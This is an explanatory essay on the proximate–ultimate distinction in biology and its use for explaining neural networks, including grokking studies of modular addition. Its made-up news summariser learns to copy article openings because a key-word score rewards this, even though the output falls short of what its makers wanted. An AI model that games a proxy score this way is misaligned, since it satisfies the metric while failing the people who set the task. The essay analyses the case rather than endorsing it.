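Someone might object that this is the proximate–ultimate distinction under new names. Haddad accepts that they are similar but says she is analysing how research programmes use the concept of reciprocal causation, which Mayr's terms do not describe. The division is also not clean. Haddad acknowledges in a note that most models of niche construction are population-level models from population genetics. And when a short-term process such as learning changes which traits spread, an account limited to the longer timescale omits one of the causes of that spread. Differences of scale can explain why two groups of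 biologists misunderstand each other, but they don't show that either group can always ignore the other's results.

### Whether development can interact with selection

Hazelwood (2023), in *An Emerging Dilemma for Reciprocal Causation*, separates two claims that go by the same name. One is that organisms and their environments affect each other. He accepts this, since a person can build a fire and the fire can then warm the person. Lewontin expressed the idea in 1983 with a pair of coupled equations, which in general form are

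dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

The organism O and the environment E each change at a rate that depends on both. For migration, by contrast, the rate of change of E would depend on E alone.

Hazelwood rejects a stronger claim, that the *process* of niche construction and the *process* of natural selection cause each other. He finds it in later work by Laland and others who want to extend evolutionary theory. He argues that the claim fails whether or not natural selection is an emergent causal process.

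He calls a process emergent if it consists of what individuals do but has features that no individual has. Suppose a population of beetles goes from one green beetle for every two purple ones to one for every three, because the colours differ in fitness. Many different sets of births and deaths could have produced this change, and no single beetle underwent it. If selection is emergent in this sense, niche construction is one of the activities that make it up, and so does not cause it, because a part does not cause the whole it belongs to. Similarly, faster molecules mean a higher temperature, but many philosophers would deny that the molecules' average energy *causes* the temperature.

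Hazelwood borrows a test from the philosopher James Woodward. Two variables can be cause and effect only if it is possible in principle to set each one independently of the other. Total cholesterol and low-density cholesterol fail the test, because nobody can change low-density cholesterol while holding both high-density cholesterol and the total fixed. Hazelwood thinks niche construction and selection fail it too, because if we change whether an animal modifies its environment, we thereby change the fitness differences that make up selection.

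If selection is not an emergent causal process, then either it causes nothing or it is a cause that acts on single individuals. If it causes nothing, it cannot be half of a causal cycle. Hazelwood thinks the second option makes no sense, because selection requires differences in fitness and one individual cannot differ from itself.

The argument is at its most convincing when the building and the selecting happen together. It seems weaker for the earthworms. Worms that died long ago loosened the soil, and selection now acts on living worms. The old digging is not part of today's births and deaths, and someone could in principle alter the soil while leaving the living worms' behaviour alone. Hazelwood could answer that selection on earthworms is one long process that includes the old digging, but then the disagreement is about where a process begins and ends. The definition he quotes from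 Laland and others says that A causes B and that B *subsequently* causes A, which fits the delayed case. (A network whose outputs end up in the training data of a later network would have the same delay.)

Hazelwood argues that even if the dilemma succeeds, niche construction still belongs in evolutionary explanations. He distinguishes selection from its product, a change in how common different traits are. An animal that alters the environment can cause such a change in later generations.

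Rama reaches a similar conclusion by adopting the statisticalist view, which Hazelwood rejects. On this view, all the causes of evolution are events in the lives of individuals, and natural selection is a statistical description of their combined effect, not a force or a cause. For instance, if three long-tailed peacocks father nine, three and no chicks, the fitness of long tails in this group is the average, four. Hens' choices can change how many chicks each male has, and the average changes arithmetically as a result, but the hens don't interact with the average itself.

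On this view, reciprocal causation involves only proximate causes. Rama describes his garden, where a blackbird nests in a lemon tree, the tree grows towards the light between buildings, and his cat climbs it to reach the cat next door. In each case an organism interacts with its surroundings, not with natural selection. He thinks his opponents confuse the environment of an individual, which is a proximate cause, with selection on a population. This leads them to ask how much of a trait's evolution comes from development and how much from selection, a question he considers meaningless. Whether a trait first arose as a flexible response to the environment or from a mutation, it had to develop in individuals and was then subject to selection.

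Rama wants development included in evolutionary biology, though "wholly proximate" may sound like support for Mayr. He uses "statistical reciprocity" for the effects that individuals' interactions with their surroundings have on populations, and he wants biologists to write new equations for population change that include them. His argument against two interacting levels of causes depends on the statisticalist view, which many philosophers reject because they think selection is a cause. His advice to include development in population models does not depend on that view, and Hazelwood, who thinks selection is a cause, would also give development a place in evolutionary explanations.

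### Which claim survives

Nobody in this debate shows that the two questions are the same, and Laland and his co-authors do not try to. But the claim that the two answers can share causes holds up, because the hens' preferences appear in both and none of the replies gives a reason to remove them from either. This counts against Mayr's use of the distinction in 1984 to dismiss Ho and Saunders, but not against the lean version, which never restricted the causes an ultimate explanation may cite.

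The claim that neither question can be answered alone is too strong as a general claim. To explain the peacock's tail, a biologist needs to know what hens preferred, but may not need to know how their brains produced the preference. If the preference varies with upbringing, the biologist needs more detail, because the course of evolution then depends on how hens learn. In these examples, the physiological explanation depends very little on the evolutionary one, because a physiologist can study the hen's brain or the worm's organs as they are now.

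How often evolutionary biologists need such detail is an empirical question. Laland and colleagues propose that biologists should expect reciprocal causation by default and treat one-way causation as the special case where feedback is small enough to ignore. Their examples are good reasons to look for feedback, but they don't measure how large it usually is. For a given trait, the useful test is whether a change in the proximate process would have changed which variants spread. Hens' preferences pass this test, and so does the soil-working of ancestral earthworms if it altered selection on later worms' organs. A warbler's physiological response to shortening days doesn't affect when winter comes, so biologists have no comparable reason to include it in the explanation of why warblers migrate.

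## Other ways to divide the questions about an organism or a network

Laland and colleagues objected to how Mayr separated two kinds of explanation, but they still used two. Other biologists and philosophers think that two are too few, or that Mayr drew the line in the wrong place. They developed their schemes with organisms in mind, and a made-up network makes it easier to compare what each scheme would require of someone studying a machine.

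Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a pretrained language model to summarise news articles. For every training article, an editor has written a summary and marked ten key words in it. A program gives the model one point for each of those words that appears in its own summary, and the training objective is the average score. News writers usually put the main facts first, so summaries that copy an article's opening sentences score 8 on average. Summaries that put the facts in different words score 5, because synonyms earn nothing. After training, the model nearly always copies the opening. Why does it copy?

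### Tinbergen's four questions

Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology (the study of animal behaviour), divided the explanation of a behaviour into four questions, about its mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history. A biologist can ask the same questions about the horse's single-toed hoof, an example that Brown uses: how it works when the horse runs, how it forms as the animal grows, what advantage it gives, and by what steps it evolved from a three-toed foot. Biologists commonly class mechanism and development as proximate, and function and evolutionary history as ultimate.

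For the summariser, the four questions lead to different research:

- Mechanism: which attention modules carry words from the start of the article to the output? Activation patching can test an answer.
- Development: when did copying become the usual response? A researcher can compare checkpoints, starting with the pretrained model, which may already have copied now and then.
- Function: what does copying achieve that helps to explain why the model does it? Here it brings in key words.
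- Evolutionary history: what did this model take over from earlier ones? It has their transformer architecture, and the company may also have borrowed the practice of scoring summaries by shared words.

Separating mechanism from development is useful because a researcher could trace every step of the copying circuit and still not know whether it formed during pretraining or reinforcement learning.

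Bergman and Beehner (2021) dispute the usual grid of two proximate and two ultimate questions. According to Boise State University's *Updating Tinbergen*, part of an online textbook, they argue that Tinbergen never intended it. They arrange mechanism, development and evolutionary history as causes on longer and longer timescales, and they treat present function as a consequence. This arrangement guards against mistaking a present function for a cause. Copied sentences let a reader check a summary against the article quickly, which might be called the function of copying, but that benefit cannot explain why the model learned to copy, because the program gave no points for it.

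### Tinbergen's questions applied to machines

In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed a field that would study AI systems much as ethologists study animals. They were concerned with the algorithms that rank news, set prices, trade in financial markets and drive cars. They argued that people often cannot predict what such a system will do even with its source code, and that outsiders rarely have the code because companies keep it and the training data secret. Most of the people studying these systems were the engineers who built them, and they mainly measured performance on set tasks. Rahwan and colleagues wanted behavioural scientists to join the engineers and run experiments on how the systems affect people and each other.

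Tinbergen's four questions were adopted as the framework for this field. *Concept 1*, which describes the work of a research centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, restates the machine version of the questions. Machines have mechanisms that produce their behaviour. They undergo development, which brings information from the environment into that behaviour. Their behaviour has consequences that make certain machines more or less common in certain environments. They also have evolutionary histories, through which past environments and human decisions still influence them.

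For the summariser, "function" in this scheme would be whatever leads newspapers to adopt this model instead of a rival, which is not the same as collecting key words. For instance, newspapers might like that copied sentences contain few new errors, although nobody scored the model for that.

The Max Planck centre now uses the scheme to organise its research questions. *Machine Behavior & Agency*, from the education project OpenEvo, recommends it to schools as a tool for thinking about where AI systems come from, and adds that students should critically map the similarities and differences between humans and machines. Neither answers all four questions for a single trained network, and anyone who tries must first decide which question training falls under.

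### Two places for the training run

An animal has a life, and its species has a history. A network's training run could stand in for either.

Suppose that training is the network's development. This fits the machine version of Tinbergen's scheme well, since training is the obvious way for a network to take in information from its environment. The evolutionary history is then the succession of architectures, datasets and released models, in which developers copy what worked and drop the rest. Both the forward pass and the training run are proximate causes. The program gave more points for copied sentences, and this is part of a proximate explanation because it concerns how this one network developed. An ultimate explanation would cover why developers were using this architecture and this kind of score at all, perhaps because earlier summarisers built the same way had sold well.

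Training can instead be treated as the network's evolution. The weights change over many small steps, and the finished weights correspond to the genetic constitution that an animal starts life with. On this view, the only proximate causes are the forward pass and anything that changes during a conversation, while the training text, the score and the updates are all ultimate causes. The succession of architectures becomes an earlier part of the same history, or a set of background conditions for it. Development has no obvious counterpart, because all the weights are in place before the network is used. The nearest candidate is the change in its activations over a long prompt.

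OLMo 3's developers trained copies of one pretrained model in three different ways. The resulting models can be compared to identical triplets adopted by different families partway through childhood, if training is development, or to three species with a common ancestor, if training is evolution.

Two researchers could therefore agree about every update in a training run and still disagree about whether their explanation was proximate or ultimate, much as biologists do about culture. They can avoid the confusion by saying whether they mean the forward pass, the training run or the history of earlier models. They can also draw the line between proximate and ultimate causes at the end of training, as in the "Paris" example. Training then counts as an ultimate cause, but this doesn't commit them to the view that it resembles natural selection.

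### What a network is for

Moving the line between proximate and ultimate causes does not resolve a different ambiguity, between a trait's history and its purpose. Scholl and Pigliucci report that Haig would therefore replace Mayr's distinction with one between "how come?" and "what for?"

An accidental feature of a network has an origin but no function. Suppose the company trains its summariser twice, with the articles in a different order each time. One model writes dates as "3 March" and the other as "March 3", and both formats earn the same points. The order of the articles explains how this difference came about, but neither format has a function.

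Gardner, in *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design* (2013), would restrict the word "ultimate" to a trait's adaptive rationale, the answer to "what for?". He objects that Laland and colleagues' broader usage lets random drift supply an ultimate explanation. By his definition, the date format has no ultimate explanation, whereas by the broader one, the chance order of the articles is its ultimate explanation. Both sides would accept the same facts about the training run, so this is a disagreement about a word, and Haig's pair of questions avoids it.

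"What for?" is harder to answer for a network than for an organism, because a network has makers. Nobody designed the warbler, so a biologist who says what its response to day length is for usually means the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Someone who asks what an attention module in the summariser is for might mean any of three things:

- The makers' intention: the company wanted readers to learn the news from a short, clear text.
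- The written objective: the program counts key words, and training raises the average count.
- The effect that training reinforced: the module carries the article's opening sentences into the output, and updates strengthened it because in the training articles this raised the score.

A useful description of a reinforced effect names the particular contribution to the score, rather than just a higher score, which is the objective. Apart from accidents and side effects, everything that reinforcement learning strengthens helped to raise the score, so citing a higher score doesn't distinguish one reinforced effect from another. Similarly, natural selection favoured both hearts and kidneys because they helped animals to survive and reproduce, but a biologist who asks what a heart is for expects to hear that it pumps blood.

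The three standards favour different outputs when an article is unusual. For example, a report on a hospital's closure might open with several sentences about a nurse's drive to work. The model copies those sentences, which contain only 2 of the editor's ten key words. A readable summary would contain 5, and a bare list of every name, place and figure in the article would contain 9 but be unpleasant to read. The company wanted the readable summary, while the list would score best on the written objective. The attention module has done what training strengthened it to do, but its output is poor by the other two standards.

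Even the reinforced effect is open to more than one description. In nearly all the training articles, the opening sentences contained the main facts, so the training record fits "repeating the opening" and "passing on the main facts" equally well. The hospital article shows which of these the trained weights do. A researcher who uses that result to decide what the module was for is relying on a fact about the present mechanism to interpret the history. (Whether a network can have a goal of its own, different from its objective, is a further question.)

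### Individual causes and population statistics

Ariew (2003) would replace Mayr's distinction with another, which Scholl and Pigliucci summarise as a contrast between causal explanations of individuals and statistical explanations of populations. For the hoof, the causal explanation is how one horse's leg bones grew, and the statistical explanation is that ancestral horses with smaller side toes survived and reproduced at higher rates.

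Before applying this contrast to a network, a researcher has to find a population. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts one network, with no rivals competing against it. In reinforcement learning, however, the possible responses to a prompt can serve as a population. Sort them into types, and let p_i be the probability of type i, r_i its average score, and r̄ the average score over all types. Suppose, as a simplification, that one adjustable number z_i controls each type, with p_i proportional to e^(z_i). Then the slope of the average score as z_i increases is

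∂r̄/∂z_i = p_i (r_i − r̄)

If the pretrained model copies the opening in 20% of its responses and rewrites the facts in the other 80%, the average score is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6. The slope for copying is 0.2 × (8 − 5.6) = 0.48, so training makes copying more common. Bare lists would score 9, but if they make up one in a million responses, their slope is about 0.0000034, so training could leave the highest-scoring kind of summary almost as rare as before.

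Population geneticists use a very similar formula. If w_i is the average number of offspring of type i, and w̄ the average for the whole population, the share p_i of type i changes in one generation by p_i (w_i − w̄)/w̄. Neither formula describes how an individual horse or response came to be as it was. The formula for the model also only roughly describes a real network, because all the responses come from the same weights and a step that favours one type affects the rest.

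An individual-level explanation of the same training would follow one article through one forward pass, record which sentences the model copied and how they scored, and trace the change in the weights. Ariew's distinction therefore divides explanations of a single training run into two kinds, whereas Mayr's places the whole run under either proximate or ultimate causes, depending on the researcher's choice.

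The answer also depends on which population the researcher picks. If the company repeated the training twenty times and nineteen of the models ended up copying, that result would be a good reason to expect copying from this set-up, but it would not explain the run that turned out differently.

### Many contrasts, and changes in a mechanism

According to Scholl and Pigliucci, Calcott (2013) thinks that Mayr's distinction captures only one of many contrasts that biologists can usefully explain. Someone might ask why the summariser copies rather than rewrites, why it takes the opening rather than the ending, or why it copies now when an earlier checkpoint did not. The scoring rule helps explain why it copies rather than rewrites, and the habits of news writers explain why it takes the opening rather than the ending. To explain the difference between the checkpoints, a researcher has to compare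 their mechanisms.

Calcott uses the term "lineage explanation" for an account of how a trait evolved through a series of small changes in the mechanism behind it. Brown's example is again the hoof. A lineage explanation describes each change in development that led from a three-toed foot to a single-toed one, without mentioning selection or populations. She concludes that such explanations fall outside Mayr's scheme, because they are historical but concern mechanisms in individuals. That seems right if an ultimate explanation has to be about populations. The lean version accommodates them more easily, because a lineage explanation helps explain how the present mechanism arose.

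*Notes on ACAAPNZ 2008 II* (2008), a listener's report of a conference talk, describes how Calcott presented the idea. In his example, a child has taken chocolate from the top shelf of a kitchen. One explanation is that the child loves chocolate, and another is that there was a stool to stand on. Calcott compared the child's motive to what drives an evolutionary change, and the stool to what makes the change possible. He also compared a lineage explanation to origami instructions, in which each drawing shows the folds that lead to the next.

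In the summariser, the score corresponds to the child's love of chocolate. The stool might correspond to a set of attention modules that the model already used, after pretraining, to repeat names and quotations from earlier in a text. A researcher could compare checkpoints to give a step-by-step account of how training changed the network. Perhaps the modules first began to respond to whole sentences, then to sentences at the start of an article, and later updates weakened the parts of the network that supply synonyms. Each step would be a claim about mechanism that the researcher could test by patching and state without mentioning key words. But the researcher would need the score to explain why training changed the network in this direction rather than another.

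The listener raised a fair objection to Calcott's hope that the distinction would calm the dispute between the two groups of biologists. Some of those who study development also claim that in evolution, bodies often respond to a new environment first and genetic changes follow. Sorting explanations into kinds cannot establish whether that is true, or how much a network's final mechanism depends on the score and how much on what pretraining had already made easy.

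The table sets each scheme beside its counterparts for the summariser that copies openings.

| Scheme | What it separates | Counterparts in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Mayr, with the line at the end of training | Proximate and ultimate explanations | How the trained weights copy the opening; why training produced weights that do so |
| Tinbergen, with training as development (fits Rahwan and colleagues) | Mechanism; development; function; evolutionary history | The forward pass; the training run; effects that lead people to keep or adopt the model; earlier architectures, datasets and models |
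| Tinbergen, with training as evolution | Mechanism; development; function; evolutionary history | The forward pass; perhaps changes over a long prompt; the effect that updates reinforced; the training run, with earlier models as its background |
| Haig | "How come?" and "what for?" | The causes of copying, accidents included; the makers' intention, the written objective or the reinforced effect |
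| Gardner | Adaptive mechanism and adaptive rationale | How the model copies; what copying contributed to the score |
| Ariew | Individual causes and population statistics | One response and the update that followed; the frequencies and average scores of types of response |
| Calcott | Many contrasts, including one stage of a mechanism with the next | Copying rather than rewriting; the opening rather than the ending; the copying circuit at successive checkpoints |

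## The case that the distinction carries over to networks

According to Laland and colleagues' causal diagrams, a biologist can ignore an earthworm's history only if they know its present state in detail, including the soil around it. Engineers have nearly all of a trained network's relevant state in a file. If they copy the weights to another machine and run them a year later, the same prompt will give the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences.

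Write H for everything that happened in training: the data and their order, the objective, and the random starting weights. For a given architecture,

P(y | x, θ, H) = P(y | x, θ)

Once the weights and the input are fixed, the network's history makes no further difference to its output. In the one-weight model f(x; θ) = θx, training might have raised the weight from 1 to 3 or lowered it from 5 to 3, or someone might have typed in the 3. In each case an input of 4 gives 12. The same is true of a network of any size, provided that the weights stay fixed while it runs and that x includes everything the model receives, such as notes saved from an earlier conversation.

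This result is about prediction, and it applies only to someone who has the weights and can run them. It also means that an explanation of how θ turns x into y doesn't have to mention H, since the same explanation would hold for two networks with the same weights and different histories. It doesn't explain why a network has these weights rather than others, because both sides of the equation take θ as given. Nor does it show how to find a mechanism among billions of weights, and some researchers argue that they need the history to do that.

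If Mayr's distinction carries over cleanly, researchers should be able to explain a network's outputs from its weights, explain its weights from its training, and check each explanation separately. They have come closest to this with a small network that adds numbers.

### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, a sum starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. A clock works this way with a modulus of 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers for training and kept the rest to test whether the network could do sums it hadn't been trained on.

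The network soon got every training sum right and nearly every test sum wrong. It had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". (It also shows how narrow the screening-off result is. Anyone who knows only that the network gets all its training sums right, and has not run it on new ones, would predict its answers much better after learning how long it had trained.)

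Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as a point on a circle. If the modulus were 7, for example, the number a would lie at the angle 2πka/7. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far round the circle the point moves when a increases by 1. With k = 1, it moves about 51.4 degrees.

Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 with a modulus of 7. The network's first layer supplies the cosine and sine of the angle for each number. For 5 these are −0.22 and −0.97, and for 4 they are −0.90 and −0.43. Later parts of the network combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

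cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The results are −0.22 and 0.97, which are the cosine and sine for the number 2. The network has added two angles by multiplying and adding ordinary numbers.

It then gives every possible answer c a score, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7), and the software turns the scores into probabilities. For 5 + 4 with k = 1, the scores are:

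| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The correct answer, 2, scores highest, and this works for any pair. A cosine reaches 1 only at a whole number of turns, so k(a + b − c) must be a multiple of 7. Since 7 is prime and k is not a multiple of 7, a + b − c must itself be a multiple of 7, which is true for only one c from 0 to 6.

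With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give the answers on either side of the right one a score of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's score of 1. Adding the scores from several frequencies makes the right answer stand out more clearly. For modulus 7, the scores for k = 1, 2 and 3 add up to 3 for the right answer and to −0.5 for every wrong one.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were prominent in its representation of the input numbers, and its later parts used five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For 433 of its 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million output scores.

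Nanda and colleagues also removed the five frequencies from the network's scores one at a time, and each time the loss rose significantly. When they kept those five and removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%. The neurons affect the scores through ten combinations of activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When they blocked those ten combinations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

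### Why the network stopped memorising

None of this explains why training produced a network that adds on a circle. The network already had almost no loss once it had memorised the training sums, so it is strange that training kept changing it.

Part of the answer is weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. It amounts to training on a total loss of

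L = L_fit + ½α‖θ‖²

where L_fit measures the errors, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets how strongly training penalises large weights. Once the errors are nearly gone, training can still reduce the second term.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains a model with three weights to add three numbers, using a single example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example. With weights of 3, 0 and 0, however, the model outputs 6 for 2 + 5 + 1. With weights of 1, 1 and 1, it adds any three numbers correctly, and the sum of squared weights is 3 instead of 9. From every starting point tried, training first found weights that fit the example and then moved straight towards the fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares.

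Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, apply this idea to modular addition. They suppose two kinds of circuit can fit the training sums, one that memorises them and one that computes them. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally large scores with smaller weights. The memorising circuit must store something for almost every example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows. The computing circuit needs the same weights however many examples there are. As a made-up illustration, suppose that, for equally large scores, memorising needs 0.02 units of weight per example and computing needs 20 units in total. Memorising is then more efficient below 1,000 examples, and computing is more efficient above that.

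Varma and colleagues argue that the delay depends on speed as well as efficiency, because training builds the computing circuit more slowly and the memorising one appears first. In a small simulation, they removed each factor in turn. When the two circuits formed at the same speed, test performance improved along with training performance. The computing circuit never took over when it was the less efficient one.

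The theory implied effects that nobody had yet observed. If a critical dataset size exists, a network that has already learned to add should go back to memorising if its training continues on a small enough subset of the same data. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". They predicted that test accuracy would fall sharply around the critical size and that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy. Both predictions held. This is hard to explain as luck, since the continued training used only a subset of the examples the network had already seen.

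Another of their findings is weaker support. Near the critical size, a network might end with a mixture of the two circuits and middling test accuracy, and at least 6 of 200 runs clearly did. But the theory was also consistent with every run ending with one circuit or the other, so finding no mixtures would not have refuted it.

### Why waves rather than some other method

Varma and colleagues explain why a general method replaced a memorised table, but not why that method uses waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) take up that question in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They construct a network that fits every sum without a wave pattern in its weights, which shows that the task does not require the pattern.

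Their explanation uses the margin, which for a single sum is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The margin of a dataset is the smallest margin among its examples. Scaling up a network's weights can widen all its margins, so Morwani and colleagues compare networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies every output by a fixed power of that factor. The theorem shows that, with very slight weight decay, the weights that minimise such a network's total loss have nearly the largest possible margin for their size.

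The modulus 7 example shows roughly why a large margin favours many frequencies. In the table above, the margin is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If each of the three frequencies instead contributes a third of the score, the right answer still scores 1 and every wrong answer scores −0.17, so the margin is 1.17. No other division gives a larger margin, because the seven scores always add up to zero, so the highest wrong score is lowest when all the wrong scores are equal.

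Individual neurons should nevertheless specialise. A neuron has one set of weights for each input number and another for the output, and each set can be broken down into waves. The neuron's contribution to the average margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies three strengths together:

u₁v₁w₁ + u₂v₂w₂ + …

Suppose the squares of all these strengths can add up to at most 3. If the neuron uses only one frequency, each strength is 1 and the total is 1. If it uses two frequencies equally, each strength is 0.71 and the total falls to 0.71.

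Morwani and colleagues prove the full result under these conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer without biases, and each neuron squares the sum of its inputs.
- It has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, where p is the modulus, an odd prime. For p = 113 this means 448.
- The training data include every possible pair.
- The size of the weights is the L₂,₃ norm: take the length of each neuron's list of weights, cube it, add up the cubes and take the cube root.

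The largest margin is then √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)). In every network that reaches it, each neuron uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

The theorem describes the best possible network but doesn't prove that training will find it. In experiments, networks that met the theorem's conditions on architecture and weight size came close to the predicted margin. Their neurons were almost perfectly single-frequency, and every frequency was present. Networks with ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, which fall outside the theorem, came fairly close. In a typical neuron of these networks, one frequency accounted for about 90% of the strength.

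The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied also falls outside the theorem, because it had attention modules and ReLU neurons and was trained on 30% of the pairs. Most of its neurons specialised in one frequency, as the theorem would suggest, but the network relied on five frequencies rather than all 56. Margin maximisation therefore explains the specialisation well but the number of frequencies poorly.

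### A dispute over weight decay

In both explanations, training favours small weights, which later researchers have questioned. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not generalise without weight decay or similar pressure. But Varma and colleagues acknowledged that others had seen grokking without weight decay, and called this the biggest limitation of their theory. They guessed that gradient descent itself favours the same circuits, though more weakly.

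*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learned modular arithmetic late, without weight decay, while their weights grew throughout training. This refutes the claim that grokking requires weights to shrink. It is less damaging to the idea of efficiency, because efficiency and margin both compare the scores with the size of the weights. A network can become more efficient as its weights grow if its scores grow faster.

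*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) poses a more serious challenge. On this account, a network that already fits its training data can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs, until rounding errors stop it from learning anything more. Weight decay helps mainly by preventing this. If so, it need not work by favoring the more efficient of two circuits.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir's recent paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), supports the older view. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, training with very slight weight decay first fits the data quickly, then enters a slow phase that shrinks the weights while keeping the fit. They propose that this slow phase causes the late jump in test accuracy. Their proof does not show that the slow phase is the only route to generalisation, so it is compatible with the counterexamples.

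Researchers on every side of this dispute can accept the account of how the network adds on a circle. If weight decay turned out to matter only because of rounding errors, Nanda and colleagues would not have to repeat any of their interventions. Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes would lead us to expect this.

### Which answer needed the other

Nanda and colleagues established how the network adds by examining its finished weights and changing its activations. Their evidence would be just as good if someone had typed in the weights by hand instead of training the network. They already knew that the task was modular addition, but anyone could have learned that by watching the network run.

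Later explanations of *why* built on the work of Nanda and colleagues. Morwani and colleagues set out to explain the waves that Nanda's group had found. Varma and colleagues used the same discovery in some of their measurements to check that a network was computing its sums and had not memorised them.

The account of how grokking unfolds also started from the finished mechanism. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at each point in training with only the five frequencies it ended up using. The network did not use these frequencies for the first 1,400 passes through the data. The circuit then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while test accuracy stayed low. The network lost its memorised answers only after that, and test accuracy jumped. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and apply them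 to earlier checkpoints.

It may be possible to explain why a mechanism arose without first finding it. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) separate the "reverse" question of which circuit a trained network implements from the "forward" question of why training on its data should produce that circuit. They try to answer the forward question from the data alone.

They start from simple statistics, such as how often each combination of second number and answer occurs with a given first number. In modular addition, if the first number is 3, the answer is always the second number shifted three places round the circle. When a network's weights start small, these statistics determine most of the early gradient. The patterns that keep their form under every such shift are waves, so each frequency grows or shrinks almost independently of the others. If a neuron's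 three strengths at some frequency all equal s and are in step with each other, their equations reduce to

ds/dt = Cs² − λs

where C depends on the data and the network, and λ is the strength of weight decay. With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, a strength of 0.2 grows and a strength of 0.05 fades away. Weight decay therefore acts as a threshold, and the random starting weights determine which frequencies pass it.

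Wang and colleagues already knew about the circles, but their derivation does not use that knowledge. They also applied the same method to another operation, XOR, and trained networks showed the frequency they had predicted. The result holds for small two-layer networks with small starting weights, so it shows only that researchers can sometimes derive the mechanism from the training data.

Researchers can test the claim about ungrokking by measuring accuracy, without looking inside the network, but they have to examine the weights to test the claim that training favours single-frequency neurons. Explaining why training produced a particular mechanism always requires some description of that mechanism, but Nanda and colleagues didn't need a theory of training to describe the mechanism they studied.

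### Two algorithms from one training set

The explanation from margins is also less specific than it looks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on modular addition with a modulus of 59. One kind had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which treated both input numbers alike. Both learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but they used the circles differently.

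The network with ordinary attention added angles, as described above, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other network averaged the two points and computed the answer from where the average fell inside the circle. They call this method the Pizza because the answer in effect depends on which slice the average is in.

A clock face shows how the Pizza works. The numbers 3 and 5 add up to 8, as do 2 and 6, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line from the centre towards 4. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre. The method fails for 1 and 7, because they are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

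This weakness makes it possible to tell the methods apart. With w = 2πk/p, the Clock gives an answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), as before. The Pizza gives it

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

On the clock face, the extra factor is 0.87 for 3 and 5, 0.5 for 2 and 6, and 0 for 1 and 7. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with constant attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its output scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. They also found that the network combined several circles, so some could handle the pairs that others got wrong.

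Both networks had the same task, and both broadly fit the explanation from margins. Morwani and colleagues note that the same cosine identity leads to several natural algorithms. Someone who knew only the objective, the data and the theorem could predict that a network would use waves, but not whether it would use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues found what made the difference by training many more networks, with attention strengths ranging from none to full. Among networks that used circles, the Pizza dominated at low strengths and the Clock at high ones. The change between them was fairly sharp, and it came at a higher strength in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that attention makes it easy to multiply two inputs, which the Clock requires, while ordinary ReLU neurons can easily compute the absolute values that the Pizza requires. An explanation of why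 a network uses the Clock therefore has to mention its architecture as well as what it was trained on.

Even that leaves much undetermined. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) treats the Clock and the Pizza as approximations of one geometric operation, which takes a point on each of two circles and returns the point for their sum. This seems to describe correctly what both networks compute, but their intermediate steps still differ, and an isolated Pizza circle fails on sums that an isolated Clock circle gets right. Whether the two networks have the same mechanism depends on how much detail a researcher wants to explain.

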